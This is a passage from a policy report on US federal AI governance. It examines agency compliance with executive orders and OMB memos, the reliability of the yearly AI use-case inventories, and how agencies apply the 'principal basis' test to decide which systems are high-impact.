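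Some of the requirements that GAO counted as fully implemented involved very little work. The order told a board that funds technology projects to "consider" giving priority to AI, and GSA officials said the board did so by discussing the idea at two meetings. The order itself established a White House AI council, so that requirement was met immediately. GAO's audit also counted late work as fully implemented if it was complete by June 2024. GSA's framework for approving new cloud technologies, for example, was due in January 2024 and came out in late June.

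Even allowing for the selection, the central offices finished their tasks. Each task had a named owner, a short deadline and few clearance points. The President who signed the order was still in office, and the new White House council met every four to six weeks to coordinate the work. By contrast, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in the last weeks of his first term, when agencies could reasonably wonder whether the next administration would care about it.

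The compliance plans had some of the same advantages. OMB gave agencies a template, a deadline and a standard web address, as it had for the AI plans due in 2021. This time it also required agencies with no covered AI to say so in writing. Thirteen did, so outsiders no longer had to guess from a missing page whether the requirement didn't apply to those agencies or they hadn't carried it out.

### Failures at the center

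Sometimes an agency can't carry out a requirement because it is waiting for another office to act. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue its memo on agency AI by the fall of 2021. GAO reported in December 2023 that agencies could not write their own plans because OMB had not issued the memo. OMB issued it, as M-24-10, in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

Lawrence and colleagues counted the missing plans as one of seven failures. But an agency's 180 days only begin when OMB issues the memo, so by this report's definition the agencies had not yet failed. OMB's delay accounts for two of the four failures under the act, and the Office of Personnel Management accounts for the other two. It was supposed to send Congress a plan for an AI job category by May 2021, then create the category and estimate how many AI staff agencies needed by July 2022. As of November 2022, the researchers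 had found no sign that it had done so.

During this delay, agencies were buying and using AI without government-wide guidance on either. GAO warned in 2023 that they could not manage AI consistently without such guidance.

OMB can also issue guidance on time but leave out something agencies need. In March 2026, GAO published a review of how well OMB's guidance dealt with privacy in AI. GAO had assembled a panel of 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy. For example, removing personal data from a model's training set may make the model perform worse. GAO judged that OMB could reasonably address ten of the challenges. The guidance addressed two of those ten, on staff skills and on scaling up AI systems with privacy protections, and did not fully address the other eight. It also did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider when they write their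 policies.

GAO made two recommendations, and OMB did not comment on the draft.

This is a lesser failure than a missed deadline, because GAO measured the guidance against a list from its own panel and no law required OMB to cover all ten challenges. A short memo also gives discretion to agencies that know their own data better than OMB does. But M-25-21 told agencies to review their privacy policies and update them where necessary by the end of December 2025. Agencies with experienced privacy staff could work out the risks themselves, but others would have had little guidance and might have completed the review by changing only a few words.

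### Too little capacity or too little clarity

Lawrence and colleagues blame the failures mainly on too little expertise, staff and committed leadership, and argue that vague mandates made matters worse. Congress should pay for more staff if agencies lack capacity, but if they don't know what a rule requires, OMB can rewrite it at almost no cost.

Their evidence doesn't settle the matter, because they counted missing documents and did not measure any agency's staff or budget. They also acknowledge other possible explanations. An agency may ignore an order that it expects the next President to drop, or put more effort into complying when AI is central to its work. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which uses AI for scientific research, supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 inventory entries. It may have hoped that showing off its work would help it win funding.

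Large agencies were more likely to report on their AI use. In 2022, 17 of the 22 Chief Financial Officers Act agencies that the order covered had posted an inventory or a statement that they had no AI to report, compared with 22% of all 78 parent agencies. This fits the capacity explanation, since large agencies have more staff. But they also sit on the councils through which the White House gives instructions and reminders, so they may have understood the task better or felt more pressure to do it.

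The improvement between 2022 and 2024 suggests that much of the earlier failure to publish documents came from low priority and uncertainty about which agencies were covered. Agencies had not gained many AI specialists in those two years, and most asked for little or no money. The instructions on what to write were not new either, since OMB had already listed the required contents of the earlier AI plans. But OMB had left unclear which agencies had to comply. M-24-10 removed most of that doubt by applying to agencies in general, and the White House was paying attention. The improvement is weaker evidence about harder duties, such as testing a fraud model, because telling an agency that it is covered won't help much with those.

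In 2025 OMB again asked agencies for compliance plans, this time along with an AI strategy. The agencies had done nearly the same task a year earlier, so they were unlikely to have misunderstood it. Yet FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found only about 20 plans after the September 30 deadline. Nine of the Chief Financial Officers Act agencies had published neither document, and two more had published only a strategy. That leaves about 13 of the 24 with a plan, compared with 19 that met the deadline in 2024.

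Vagueness can't easily explain this decline, but a lack of staff or weaker pressure from the White House could. The decline may also have been partly a delay. A government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and NASA and the Justice Department both mentioned it when reporters asked. Justice and the Defense Department said they would post documents later.

The plans list barriers, most of which concern capacity. In 2024 the Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded", as Wang and colleagues report, and other agencies cited a shortage of skilled staff. Unclear rules were another barrier, and the Treasury complained that definitions of AI kept changing. A year later FedScoop found much the same barriers, mainly data, computing infrastructure, skills and money. The Interior Department also said the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion" among its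 staff.

It would be tempting to count these complaints and declare capacity the winner.

OMB used its template to ask agencies about barriers to using AI responsibly, which are not the same as barriers to following the rules. For example, an agency that can't get clean data for a model can still list the models it has. Agencies also have a reason to blame a lack of money rather than admit that the work wasn't a priority. Several repeated their 2024 answers almost word for word, so it isn't clear that they had reassessed the barriers.

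The 2025 cuts to federal technical staff should provide a better test of whether capacity matters most. If it does, the agencies that lost the most AI and data staff should have fallen furthest behind. The 13 requirements GAO listed as completed had included plans to recruit AI specialists through the U.S. Digital Service and similar programs. In January 2025 President Trump turned the Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, and in March GSA closed 18F, its in-house software team. The test would require staffing figures for each agency before and after the cuts, matched to what that agency then failed to do. Without those figures, the cuts are only a plausible cause of the missing plans.

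Some agencies did build up their systems over this period. The Transportation Department had published no AI plan in 2022. By 2025, by its own account, it had a committee that advises on risks to safety and rights, and a mandatory database that tracks high-impact decisions and waivers.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), by contrast, got worse or at least did not improve. It had no inventory in 2022. By mid-2023 it had posted a response, but Lawrence and colleagues still counted it as non-compliant because there was strong evidence that it used AI. Its 2024 compliance plan, like those of 23 other agencies, mentioned a governance board, but in September 2026 its inspector general reported that the board had not met. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency also had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying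 high-impact uses. It had posted its first inventory that March, two months late.

Managers told the inspector general that they had spent the past year improving computing infrastructure and network reliability, which they needed before they could adopt more advanced tools. That explanation is probably true but incomplete, because a board needs a charter and a few senior officials to meet, not a data scientist. The instruction was also clear, and the agency piloted AI while its governance work waited. One pilot, missing from the inventory, was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered it high-impact and the managers disagreed, so unclear wording may have contributed in that case.

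Low priority fits the facts about the board and the strategy better than either of the two main explanations. Outsiders had put some pressure on the agency. In May 2026, as Bracken reports, GAO admonished the SBA for not consistently following federal reporting requirements, and later that month the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill to make it report on its AI use every year. Yet in September the inspector general found that the board had not met. Extra staff or clearer wording would probably help little unless the agency's leaders also treated the task as important.

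The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but agencies don't always carry out the recommendations they accept. The Defense Department accepted seven GAO recommendations on its AI strategy, inventory and collaboration in March 2022, and by August 2024 it had carried out one.

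## What the inventories count and how their record changes

An agency can publish an inventory that leaves out AI it already uses, includes AI it will never use, or describes a system differently from the year before without explanation. In counts of missing inventories, any published inventory is a success, so these problems don't show up. Publication still matters, because outsiders can't check anything about an agency that has posted nothing.

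GAO examined the inventories for fiscal year 2022, in which 20 agencies reported AI uses. Five gave complete information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and some left out basic facts such as how far along a system was. Two agencies listed software they later decided was not AI. When the Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory to show it had fixed the problems, the auditors still found gaps.

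Agencies now fill in more of the form, but OMB changed the form for both 2024 and 2025. Anyone who wants to know whether the government is using more AI, or using it more carefully, has to separate changes in AI use from changes in reporting.

### What counts as one use

Under OMB's 2025 instructions, an AI use case is a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. The inventory therefore counts purposes, not software products, users or decisions. Two Justice Department offices that use Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a commercial records-search product, each have an entry, while a chatbot that thousands of people use may have only one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told readers of its 2024 inventory that use cases "come in various sizes".

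The totals include systems that agencies are still designing. They also include retired systems, which agencies must list one last time after they stop using them. About half of the entries for 2025 (1,818 of 3,611) were in full use or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Agencies drop many AI uses before fully deploying them. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, traced 543 uses that agencies were still planning, buying or developing in 2024. By 2025 agencies had fully deployed 75 of them and retired 128. An inventory with many planned uses therefore mostly shows what an agency would like to do.

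The stage that an agency reports can also be wrong. The inventory that Homeland Security posted in January 2026 listed a real-time translation tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as pre-deployment, with no start date. In July, ICE changed the entry to deployed and gave June 2025 as the start date, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE uses the tool in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could damage someone's case, and the department classes it as high-impact.

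OMB's form uses one date field for both the start of a pilot and full deployment, so June 2025 may be when ICE began a trial. Even so, the January entry was wrong, because a tool on trial belongs under "pilot". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, praised the detail in the corrected entry but told FedScoop that ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not". The update revealed a similar mismatch for a Coast Guard tool that spots people in distress in the water. The January inventory listed it as a pilot, although the Coast Guard had been using it since September 2024.

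Exemptions for defense, intelligence and national security systems keep some AI off the public list. An agency may also withhold an entry from the public if the law allows, for example under a Freedom of Information Act exemption, though OMB says that a wish to avoid embarrassment is not a good enough reason. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the inventories also leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) deployed.

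Inventories are also a weak guide to what staff do from day to day. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) rates them well for reliability and detail, but treats them as evidence of the uses that agencies formally acknowledge, which may not match routine use. The pilot study instead looks for signs of AI-written text in public documents.

### Research, and why NASA went from 18 entries to 425

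The inventory, like the minimum practices, exempts basic and applied research. But OMB requires an agency to list the AI if the research aims to develop a particular application for agency use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations. When in doubt, agencies should list it.

For an agency that does a lot of research, most of the total can depend on how it reads these exceptions. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which made its inventory the second largest in the government. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 inventory, not to any major change in strategy or actual use. She said the new list included research and development uses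 that NASA had not reported before.

NASA's count of 18 looks like the outlier in the series, because in fiscal year 2022 NASA was one of the two agencies with the most reported uses, according to GAO. Either NASA left out many uses in 2024 that it should have listed, or it went beyond the requirement in 2025. Its entries alone don't show which, because the form has no field for which exception makes a research project reportable.

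The Department of Energy's total rose in 2023, when the department said it had a clearer idea of what counted as research and development. It fell in 2024, then more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025. Nobody has said how much of the 2025 increase came from research.

NASA listed enough entries to make science the most common topic in the 2025 inventory. The apparent shift in federal AI toward science came mostly from a change in what NASA reported, which the topic counts alone don't show.

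### Twenty common uses, reported once

In 2025 OMB let agencies report some everyday uses of AI collectively. It listed 20 tasks, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code, transcribing meetings, sorting email and unlocking a phone with face recognition. An agency certifies which of these tasks it uses AI for and has to describe an individual use only if it is high-impact.

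OMB's reason is that separate entries for every AI feature in commercial software would be impracticable, and this is hard to dispute. AI now comes built into word processors and email. A department with 50 offices could produce 50 nearly identical and uninformative entries about meeting transcripts.

But the shortcut covers the most widely used AI. According to an OMB official cited by FedScoop, in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in the collective file. OMB did not ask in that file what data staff put into the tools or who checks the results, so a small pilot in one office may have a fuller public description than a chatbot with 10,000 users. Some agencies add useful details. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example,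 lists estimated numbers of licenses for each kind of use.

The collective list also distorts comparisons over time. In 2024, OMB asked about common commercial tasks within each entry, and 39% of agencies reported using AI to summarize long reports. In 2025, it asked each agency as a whole, and 87% reported this use. Agencies almost certainly used AI for this more often in 2025, but reporting it had also become much easier.

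OMB permits collective reporting but doesn't require it, so two agencies with the same software could have very different totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found 102 individual entries that ran on a version of Copilot.

### Why growth in 2025 was both 70% and 105%

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026. Some news reports said that federal AI uses had risen by about 70% in a year, and others said 105%. Both figures use the 2025 total of 3,611 but different totals for 2024.

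| Inventory | Entries | Agencies with entries | Growth to 3,611 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | 409% |
| 2024, as first released | 1,757 | 37 | 105% |
| 2024, later total | 2,133 | 41 | 69% |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | |

The White House released the 2024 list in December of that year, two days after agencies' disclosures were due. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reports that it had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that the total later reached 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Government Executive and Global Government Forum used the first total, which gives the 105% figure, while FedScoop and Brookings used the later one, which gives the 70% figure. The 70% figure is better because it compares two fuller lists, whereas the 105% figure includes several hundred uses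 as new in 2025 that agencies reported for 2024.

Even 70% probably overstates the growth in actual use. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the increase to 51%, and excluding the Department of Energy as well lowers it to about 40%, though some of Energy's increase may be real. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, according to Brookings, but some of them may have used AI before. The number of agencies with entries stayed at about 41, so about nine others must have dropped off the list, unless agencies were counted differently in the two years.

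Following the same agencies over time removes part of the problem. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) did this for 11 agencies and found that their reported uses rose 94%, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while the government-wide list tripled. Their reported uses of generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, rose from 32 to 282. An increase that large is hard to explain by better reporting alone, since these tools were also spreading outside government at the time.

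Earlier counts are even harder to compare. GAO counted about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022, and the 2023 public list had 710, so a chart joining the two would show federal AI use falling by 40%. The inventories GAO examined had a field for whether each use could be made public, so its total may include uses that agencies kept off their websites.

Asked whether the 2025 increase came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop: "It's probably both and also NASA." The inventories don't allow a much more precise answer.

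### Linking the same use across three releases

Totals can't show what happened to a particular system, so someone has to match its entry in one year's file to its entry in the next. Das and colleagues did this for OMB's combined files of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The files had 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries, with 10, 62 and 36 fields respectively.

None of the links between the yearly files came from identification numbers. The 2024 file had no column for them, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no number.

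The researchers instead started with entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or nearly so. They then scored each remaining pair within an agency for similarity, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the bureau at 8%. An algorithm chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score, and the lead author reviewed every pair above a threshold. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" passed as a pair, but Homeland Security's "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not.

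Matching entries across years produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, but only 254 between 2023 and 2024. In all, 150 uses appear in all three years. About 38% of the 2024 entries have no match in 2025, but the researchers rightly don't assume that those systems are gone, since an agency may have renamed one, merged it with another or moved it to a different bureau. The researchers set the matching thresholds themselves because nobody has a list of correct matches to test them against. The links probably overrepresent systems with stable names, which may be the ones whose paperwork changes least.

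The second part of the method matters more for the findings. OMB requires different answers from different entries, depending on the system's stage and risk, so a blank may mean that an agency skipped a question or that it never had to answer. The researchers worked out from each year's rules whether every entry owed an answer to every question. They then compared answers only where an entry owed one in both 2024 and 2025. (They could not do this for 2023, which had no guide to the fields.)

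How complete the inventories look depends on whether the count includes entries that didn't have to answer. Brookings reports that most 2025 entries don't say whether a contractor or the agency built the system. But OMB requires that answer only for pilots and deployed systems, and Das and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of those entries left it blank.

Emma Lurie and colleagues tried a broader comparison in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), which Das and colleagues call the closest precedent for their work. Lurie and colleagues also matched 2024 entries to 2025 entries, then looked for the same systems in two other kinds of public document, the notices agencies publish about files they keep on individuals and the requests they make before collecting information from the public. Missing identifiers again made matching difficult, as did the yearly schedule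 and entries of very different scope. One of the authors, Sorelle Friedler, had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, but researchers with no such connection had the same difficulties.

### Questions that OMB dropped or reworded

Between 2024 and 2025, OMB removed several questions that bear on whether an agency can control its AI.

In 2024, 17% of inventory entries reported complete documentation, 32% reported limited documentation and 16% reported none. The 2025 form has no field that would show whether documentation improved.

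OMB also stopped asking whether a system could make a decision or take an action with a significant effect on rights or safety without direct human involvement. In 2024, more than 60% of the answers were no. The 2025 form adds related questions about fail-safes and operator training, but an agency can train its operators well and still let a system act before any of them sees the output.

Four more questions covered computing resources, including how long a project had waited for developer tools and whether the agency had a process for requesting computing power. About one in five entries reported having no central intake or no request process, and the Justice Department left all four questions blank in its 189 entries. Das and colleagues regard the removal of these questions as a loss for accountability, because agencies often justify AI by the staff time it will save without saying what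 it costs to run. Their complaint is reasonable, but the questions were mainly for managers, and knowing how long developers waited for their software would do little to help a citizen whom an AI system has flagged for fraud.

OMB also added questions to the 2025 form. They cover the vendor's name, whether the agency has withheld the entry from the public, and why the agency decided that a use on the presumed high-impact list did not meet the definition.

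Rewording a question can create a trend by itself. Among 425 linked uses for which agencies reported in both years who had developed the system, the share with some in-house development rose from 60% to 77%. OMB changed the answer options between the two years, which may explain the rise because the systems were the same, although agencies may also have taken on more of the work.

### Answers that agencies replaced

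Sometimes the question and the system both stayed on the list, but the agency changed its answer. The new release then replaces the old one without noting the change. Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped clean and written over.

The comparison covers four questions that agencies had to answer about the same AI uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

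| Question | Linked uses that owed an answer in both years | Answers gained (from Justice) | Answers lost (from VA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the use involve personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 (100) | 90 (76) |
| What data did the agency use to train or evaluate the model? | 548 | 140 (105) | 46 (34) |
| Does it have an authorization to operate, the security approval that federal systems need? | 548 | 110 (105) | 89 (84) |

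It is very unlikely that a hundred Justice Department systems acquired a security approval status in the same year, or that dozens of VA systems lost theirs. The pattern looks much more like a headquarters decision about how to fill in the form. The government-wide averages therefore mostly reflect two departments' paperwork rather than how carefully agencies handle AI.

The Interior Department left no blanks, but its answers on security approval changed. In 2024, 75% were yes, and in 2025, 88% were no. Among the linked uses, 52 switched from yes to no. The department may have withdrawn 52 approvals, but it more likely read the question differently. An approval often covers a larger system that contains the AI, so an agency could reasonably answer either way.

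The clearest example of what readers lose is VA's entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score, a model that uses patient records. In 2024, VA reported that the model's data included diagnoses, prescriptions and social history, and that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. It also said the model involved no personally identifiable information, which is surprising for such data unless VA had removed the patients' identities. In 2025, VA left all three questions blank, so that year's entry gave outsiders no answers to challenge.

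Friedler told FedScoop that VA may be taking as much care as before and choosing to publish less, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence." The blanks are in the file OMB released in April 2026, and VA has since filled in many of its answers about safeguards.

ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated how likely a person was to evade immigration authorities, had a fuller entry. In 2024, ICE named false positives and bias as risks, listed country of origin among the demographic features, and reported an established process for contesting a result. A year later, it mentioned only false positives as a risk, no longer listed country of origin, and said that the law precluded an appeal. Das and colleagues found no explanation for these changes. ICE may have removed country of origin from the model, which might be an improvement, or it may have removed it only from the entry.

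An answer can disappear from an inventory because OMB dropped the question, the agency moved the use to a category exempt from the question, the agency left the field empty, or the system changed. Readers can't tell these reasons apart from the newest file alone.

### How OMB's instructions shape the public record

OMB causes some of these difficulties itself. Its 2025 instructions require agencies to give each use an identifier and forbid them to reuse the identifier of a retired use. Researchers could use these identifiers to follow a system from year to year, but the instructions let agencies delete the identifier column from the public version and give no reason for this. It is unclear what harm publishing the identifier could do, since the system's name and purpose appear in the same row.

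The reporting instructions were hard to find for a while, and without them a reader can't tell whether a blank in an inventory breaks the rules. OMB had posted its earlier guidance online, but FedScoop had to obtain the June 2025 version independently. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, the web page for the combined file, later pointed readers to a folder of reporting instructions.

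The timing of the safeguard questions has a larger effect. Agencies answer them only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so the public can learn about a pre-deployment test from the inventory only after deployment. If the benefits agency had put its fraud model into full use in February 2026, just after the public inventories were due on January 28, the next yearly inventory might not appear until early 2027. The model could have flagged claims for most of a year before anyone outside the agency learned whether it reported testing the model. OMB required an inventory update for the April 2026 deadline and encourages other updates during the year, but agencies decide whether to make them.

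OMB has a practical reason to wait, since an agency that is still choosing a vendor has nothing to test. That reason is weaker for a pilot, which may already affect people. For these questions, OMB treats a pilot the same as a tool that is only planned. The same applies to a tool that an agency has wrongly listed as undeployed, as ICE did with its translation software.

The rules also leave little to compare over time. Of the 1,332 uses that Das and colleagues linked across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, only 26 had to report on an impact assessment in both years. Even complete answers from all 26 could not show whether agencies in general had become better at assessing their AI.

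### The case for a shorter form

Before OMB cut the form, the Federation of American Scientists urged the government to keep the 2024 version and give agencies the resources to complete it (*A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories*, 2025). The federation argued, among other things, that a detailed inventory shows companies what the government needs, so they can build products to fit.

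The argument for a shorter form is that people don't fill in long ones. A question that most agencies skip takes up staff time and tells the public little. The burden is heaviest for small agencies, where the person who fills in the inventory may also run the computer network. Even the shorter American form is unusually demanding on some points. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared registers that cover 72 countries and found that they rarely ask about appeals, risks or external evaluation. The 2025 form asks about appeals and potential impacts, though only for deployed high-impact uses.

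Blanks became rarer in the United States after the cut. Among entries where an answer was required, the share that left blank who developed the system fell from about a fifth to under 3%, and the share that left the question on demographic variables blank fell from 58% to 35%. Fixed options also helped. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44% in 2023, when agencies described their techniques in their own words, to 99% in 2025, when they picked from a list.

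Some of the new answers contain very little information, though. Fewer were left blank, but the number of entries that named a demographic variable fell from 65 to 36, and many of the others gave only a general assurance that the agency follows the law. "Classical machine learning", one of the listed techniques, is less informative than the specific methods that some agencies had named in 2023. Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that the typical description is still a single sentence.

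It isn't clear that the shorter form caused the improvement either. If it had, agencies in general should have answered more, but most of the gains among linked uses came from the Justice Department, and VA answered less on the same form. The overall response rate for the question on security approval, which OMB kept almost unchanged, was 46% in both years. Pressure on two or three large departments to answer might have contributed as much as removing 26 fields.

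The strongest case is for a form that is short for harmless uses and long for risky ones. OMB already does some of this, since agencies answer far fewer questions about a planned tool for sorting email than about a deployed medical device. The public record of a system therefore depends heavily on whether the agency decides that it is high-impact. In 2025, agencies did not have to give a reason for moving a use from the old rights-impacting category straight to "not high-impact."

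## How agencies decide which systems need safeguards

All seven minimum practices, and most of the inventory's questions about risk, apply only if the agency decides that its system is high-impact. No outside office has to approve that decision. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that OMB defers to agencies because its one technical office could not oversee thousands of AI uses, and because an agency's own experts know the setting better, as health professionals do with medical AI. These are good reasons to let agencies decide, but not to let them decide without showing their reasoning.

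### The same test, with a different list

Both OMB memos have a general definition of the AI that needs safeguards and a list of purposes for which OMB presumes that the definition applies. Some commenters on OMB's 2023 draft wanted a complete list instead, and others wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both ideas because, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), no list could cover every use in a government with so many missions, and risk depends heavily on context.

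According to Friedler and Selbst, Canada instead has officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and a higher score brings more duties. The decision therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, although officials can lower a high score by answering questions about how they will reduce the risk.

Both OMB memos use the phrase "principal basis" to define which AI needs safeguards. Under M-24-10, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to critical services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety. M-25-21 merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. A use now falls into this category if an agency relies on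 the AI's output as a principal basis for doing or deciding something that significantly affects rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. Legal, binding and material effects all count.

The principal-basis test was already in OMB's 2024 memo. It narrowed the scope set by an earlier White House paper, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had covered any system with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people. Friedler and Selbst compared the 2024 memo with the 2025 memo and found that the AI they cover "remains largely consistent."

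OMB changed its list of covered activities more than its definition of which AI uses need safeguards. In 2024, it presumed that a use needed safeguards if an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. In 2025, it applied the presumption to AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in a listed category.

The invented fraud model's flag makes an examiner open a file that would otherwise have gone straight through. That is clearly a significant influence, so under the 2024 wording OMB presumed the model was rights-impacting. Under the 2025 wording, someone first has to ask whether the flag is a principal basis for what happens to the claim.

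Read literally, the 2025 list is nearly circular. OMB presumes that a use meets the definition only if the use already passes the hardest part of it, so the presumption adds only that the effect is significant. A program office that thinks its model is not a principal basis could conclude that the model isn't on the list, in which case the office has nothing to rebut or document.

Most agencies don't seem to read the list that way. When they label a use "presumed high-impact but determined not", they usually cite the principal-basis argument. That argument makes sense only if they treat the list as a set of subjects, such as law enforcement or hiring. OMB could remove the doubt by deleting a few words.

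The new wording should rarely change the correct classification of a system, because M-24-10 also let an agency rebut the presumption by showing that the system's output was not a principal basis for a decision or action. But in 2024 an agency had to make that case to keep an influential tool out of the category, and under the 2025 wording it might never have to.

OMB also shortened the list. Friedler and Selbst point out that it removed election infrastructure and a wide range of education uses. It also dropped AI that detects emotions or deception, and recommendations about child custody. These uses can still meet the general definition, but OMB no longer presumes that they do. The list still includes fraud detection, hiring and face recognition by law enforcement.

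### Who can rebut the presumption

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition | The CAIO, who may not delegate the decision | An "appropriate agency official" |
| What that person must produce | A documented risk assessment, specific to the system and its context | Written documentation |
| Who must receive it | OMB, within 30 days, with the supporting evidence | The CAIO; OMB if it asks |
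| Later checks | The CAIO certifies the decision every year and reassesses it after significant changes | The CAIO may reverse the decision at any time |
| What the public gets | A summary of each decision and its justification | The same |

In 2024 the program office needed the CAIO's agreement before it could proceed. Now it has to notify the CAIO, who can overrule it, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. Nothing in M-25-21 stops the official who wants the system running from also deciding that it needs no safeguards.

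The change has some merit, because a CAIO in a department with hundreds of AI uses, who probably has another senior job, could hold up harmless tools for months. But OMB also removed the requirement for a risk assessment, which it could have kept while removing the bottleneck.

M-25-21 is also inconsistent about when agencies should report these decisions to OMB. In the body of the memo, OMB asks CAIOs to provide them "upon request". In a table of deadlines at the end, OMB tells agencies to report them directly every year and 30 days after significant modifications, but the section cited there covers only waivers. An agency that follows the table will send OMB far more than one that follows the body.

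### "A person makes the decision"

Agencies that take a use out of the category tend to offer some version of this argument:

1. A person, not the AI, makes the final decision.
2. If a person makes the final decision, the AI's output is not a principal basis for it.
3. AI whose output is not a principal basis for a decision or action is not high-impact.
4. Therefore, this use is not high-impact.

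Under OMB's definition, AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision. A person usually makes the final decision, if only by signing it, but the output can still be a principal basis for that decision.

In M-25-21, OMB rejects the general rule that human oversight keeps an AI use out of the high-impact category: "A high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight." Human oversight is also one of the seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. If it were enough to take a use out of the category, an agency could adopt that one practice and avoid the other six.

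OMB also wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis". A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an agency can't show that a system doesn't need safeguards just by calling its output one factor among several.

The agency may still be right. In a footnote, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The agency then needs to show what the decision does rest on. One Homeland Security entry that Das and colleagues quote doesn't show this. It says staff may use the results only as investigative leads and never as a determining factor in enforcement, but it doesn't explain how analysts weigh a match. The rule alone is weak evidence that staff don't rely on the results.

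An agency shouldn't assume independent judgment just because it has put a person at the end of the process. In M-24-10, OMB told agencies to train operators to combat automation bias, which it defined as people's tendency to "inordinately favor suggestions from automated decision-making systems" and to overlook information that contradicts them. Das and colleagues, citing work by Ben Green, note that oversight policies often assume abilities that the reviewers don't have. This doesn't prove that the staff who use a particular tool approve whatever it suggests, and some may distrust it and ignore it.

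An agency could measure how far the fraud model's flags decide cases by comparing how often examiners overturn them with how often they are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the flags are wrong. Examiners who caught every mistake would overturn 10% of the flags. If they overturn only 1%, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors, and the flag is in effect deciding most cases. A low overturn rate alone doesn't show this, because examiners would also overturn very few flags from an excellent model. The agency has to test the model to learn how often it is wrong, and testing is one of the duties that apply only to high-impact models.

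The duty to train the operators also no longer applies. An agency can therefore avoid the safeguards by relying on a capable human reviewer, but M-25-21 then does not require it to ensure that the reviewer is capable.

Some critics blame the phrase more than the agencies. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that it was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler said that the language might confuse some officials and give a loophole to others who don't want their system covered. She proposed an easier question: "Is it part of the decision-making process?" (Friedler contributed to M-24-10, which has the same phrase in its definitions.)

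Her question is easier to answer, but it would cover too many tools. A search engine that finds the relevant regulation and software that tidies up the decision letter are both part of the process. Few agencies could carry out seven practices for every such tool, and those that tried would have less time for the fraud model. The 2024 wording, "significantly influence", was a reasonable middle position. It still requires a judgment of degree, but an official can make that judgment without ranking all the reasons for a decision.

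### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has made the most careful case for leaving some of these uses out of the category. Director Scott Kupor's August 27 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), drops the claim that a human decision-maker is enough. OPM's test is "functional, not formal" and depends on what actually supplies the justification for the decision.

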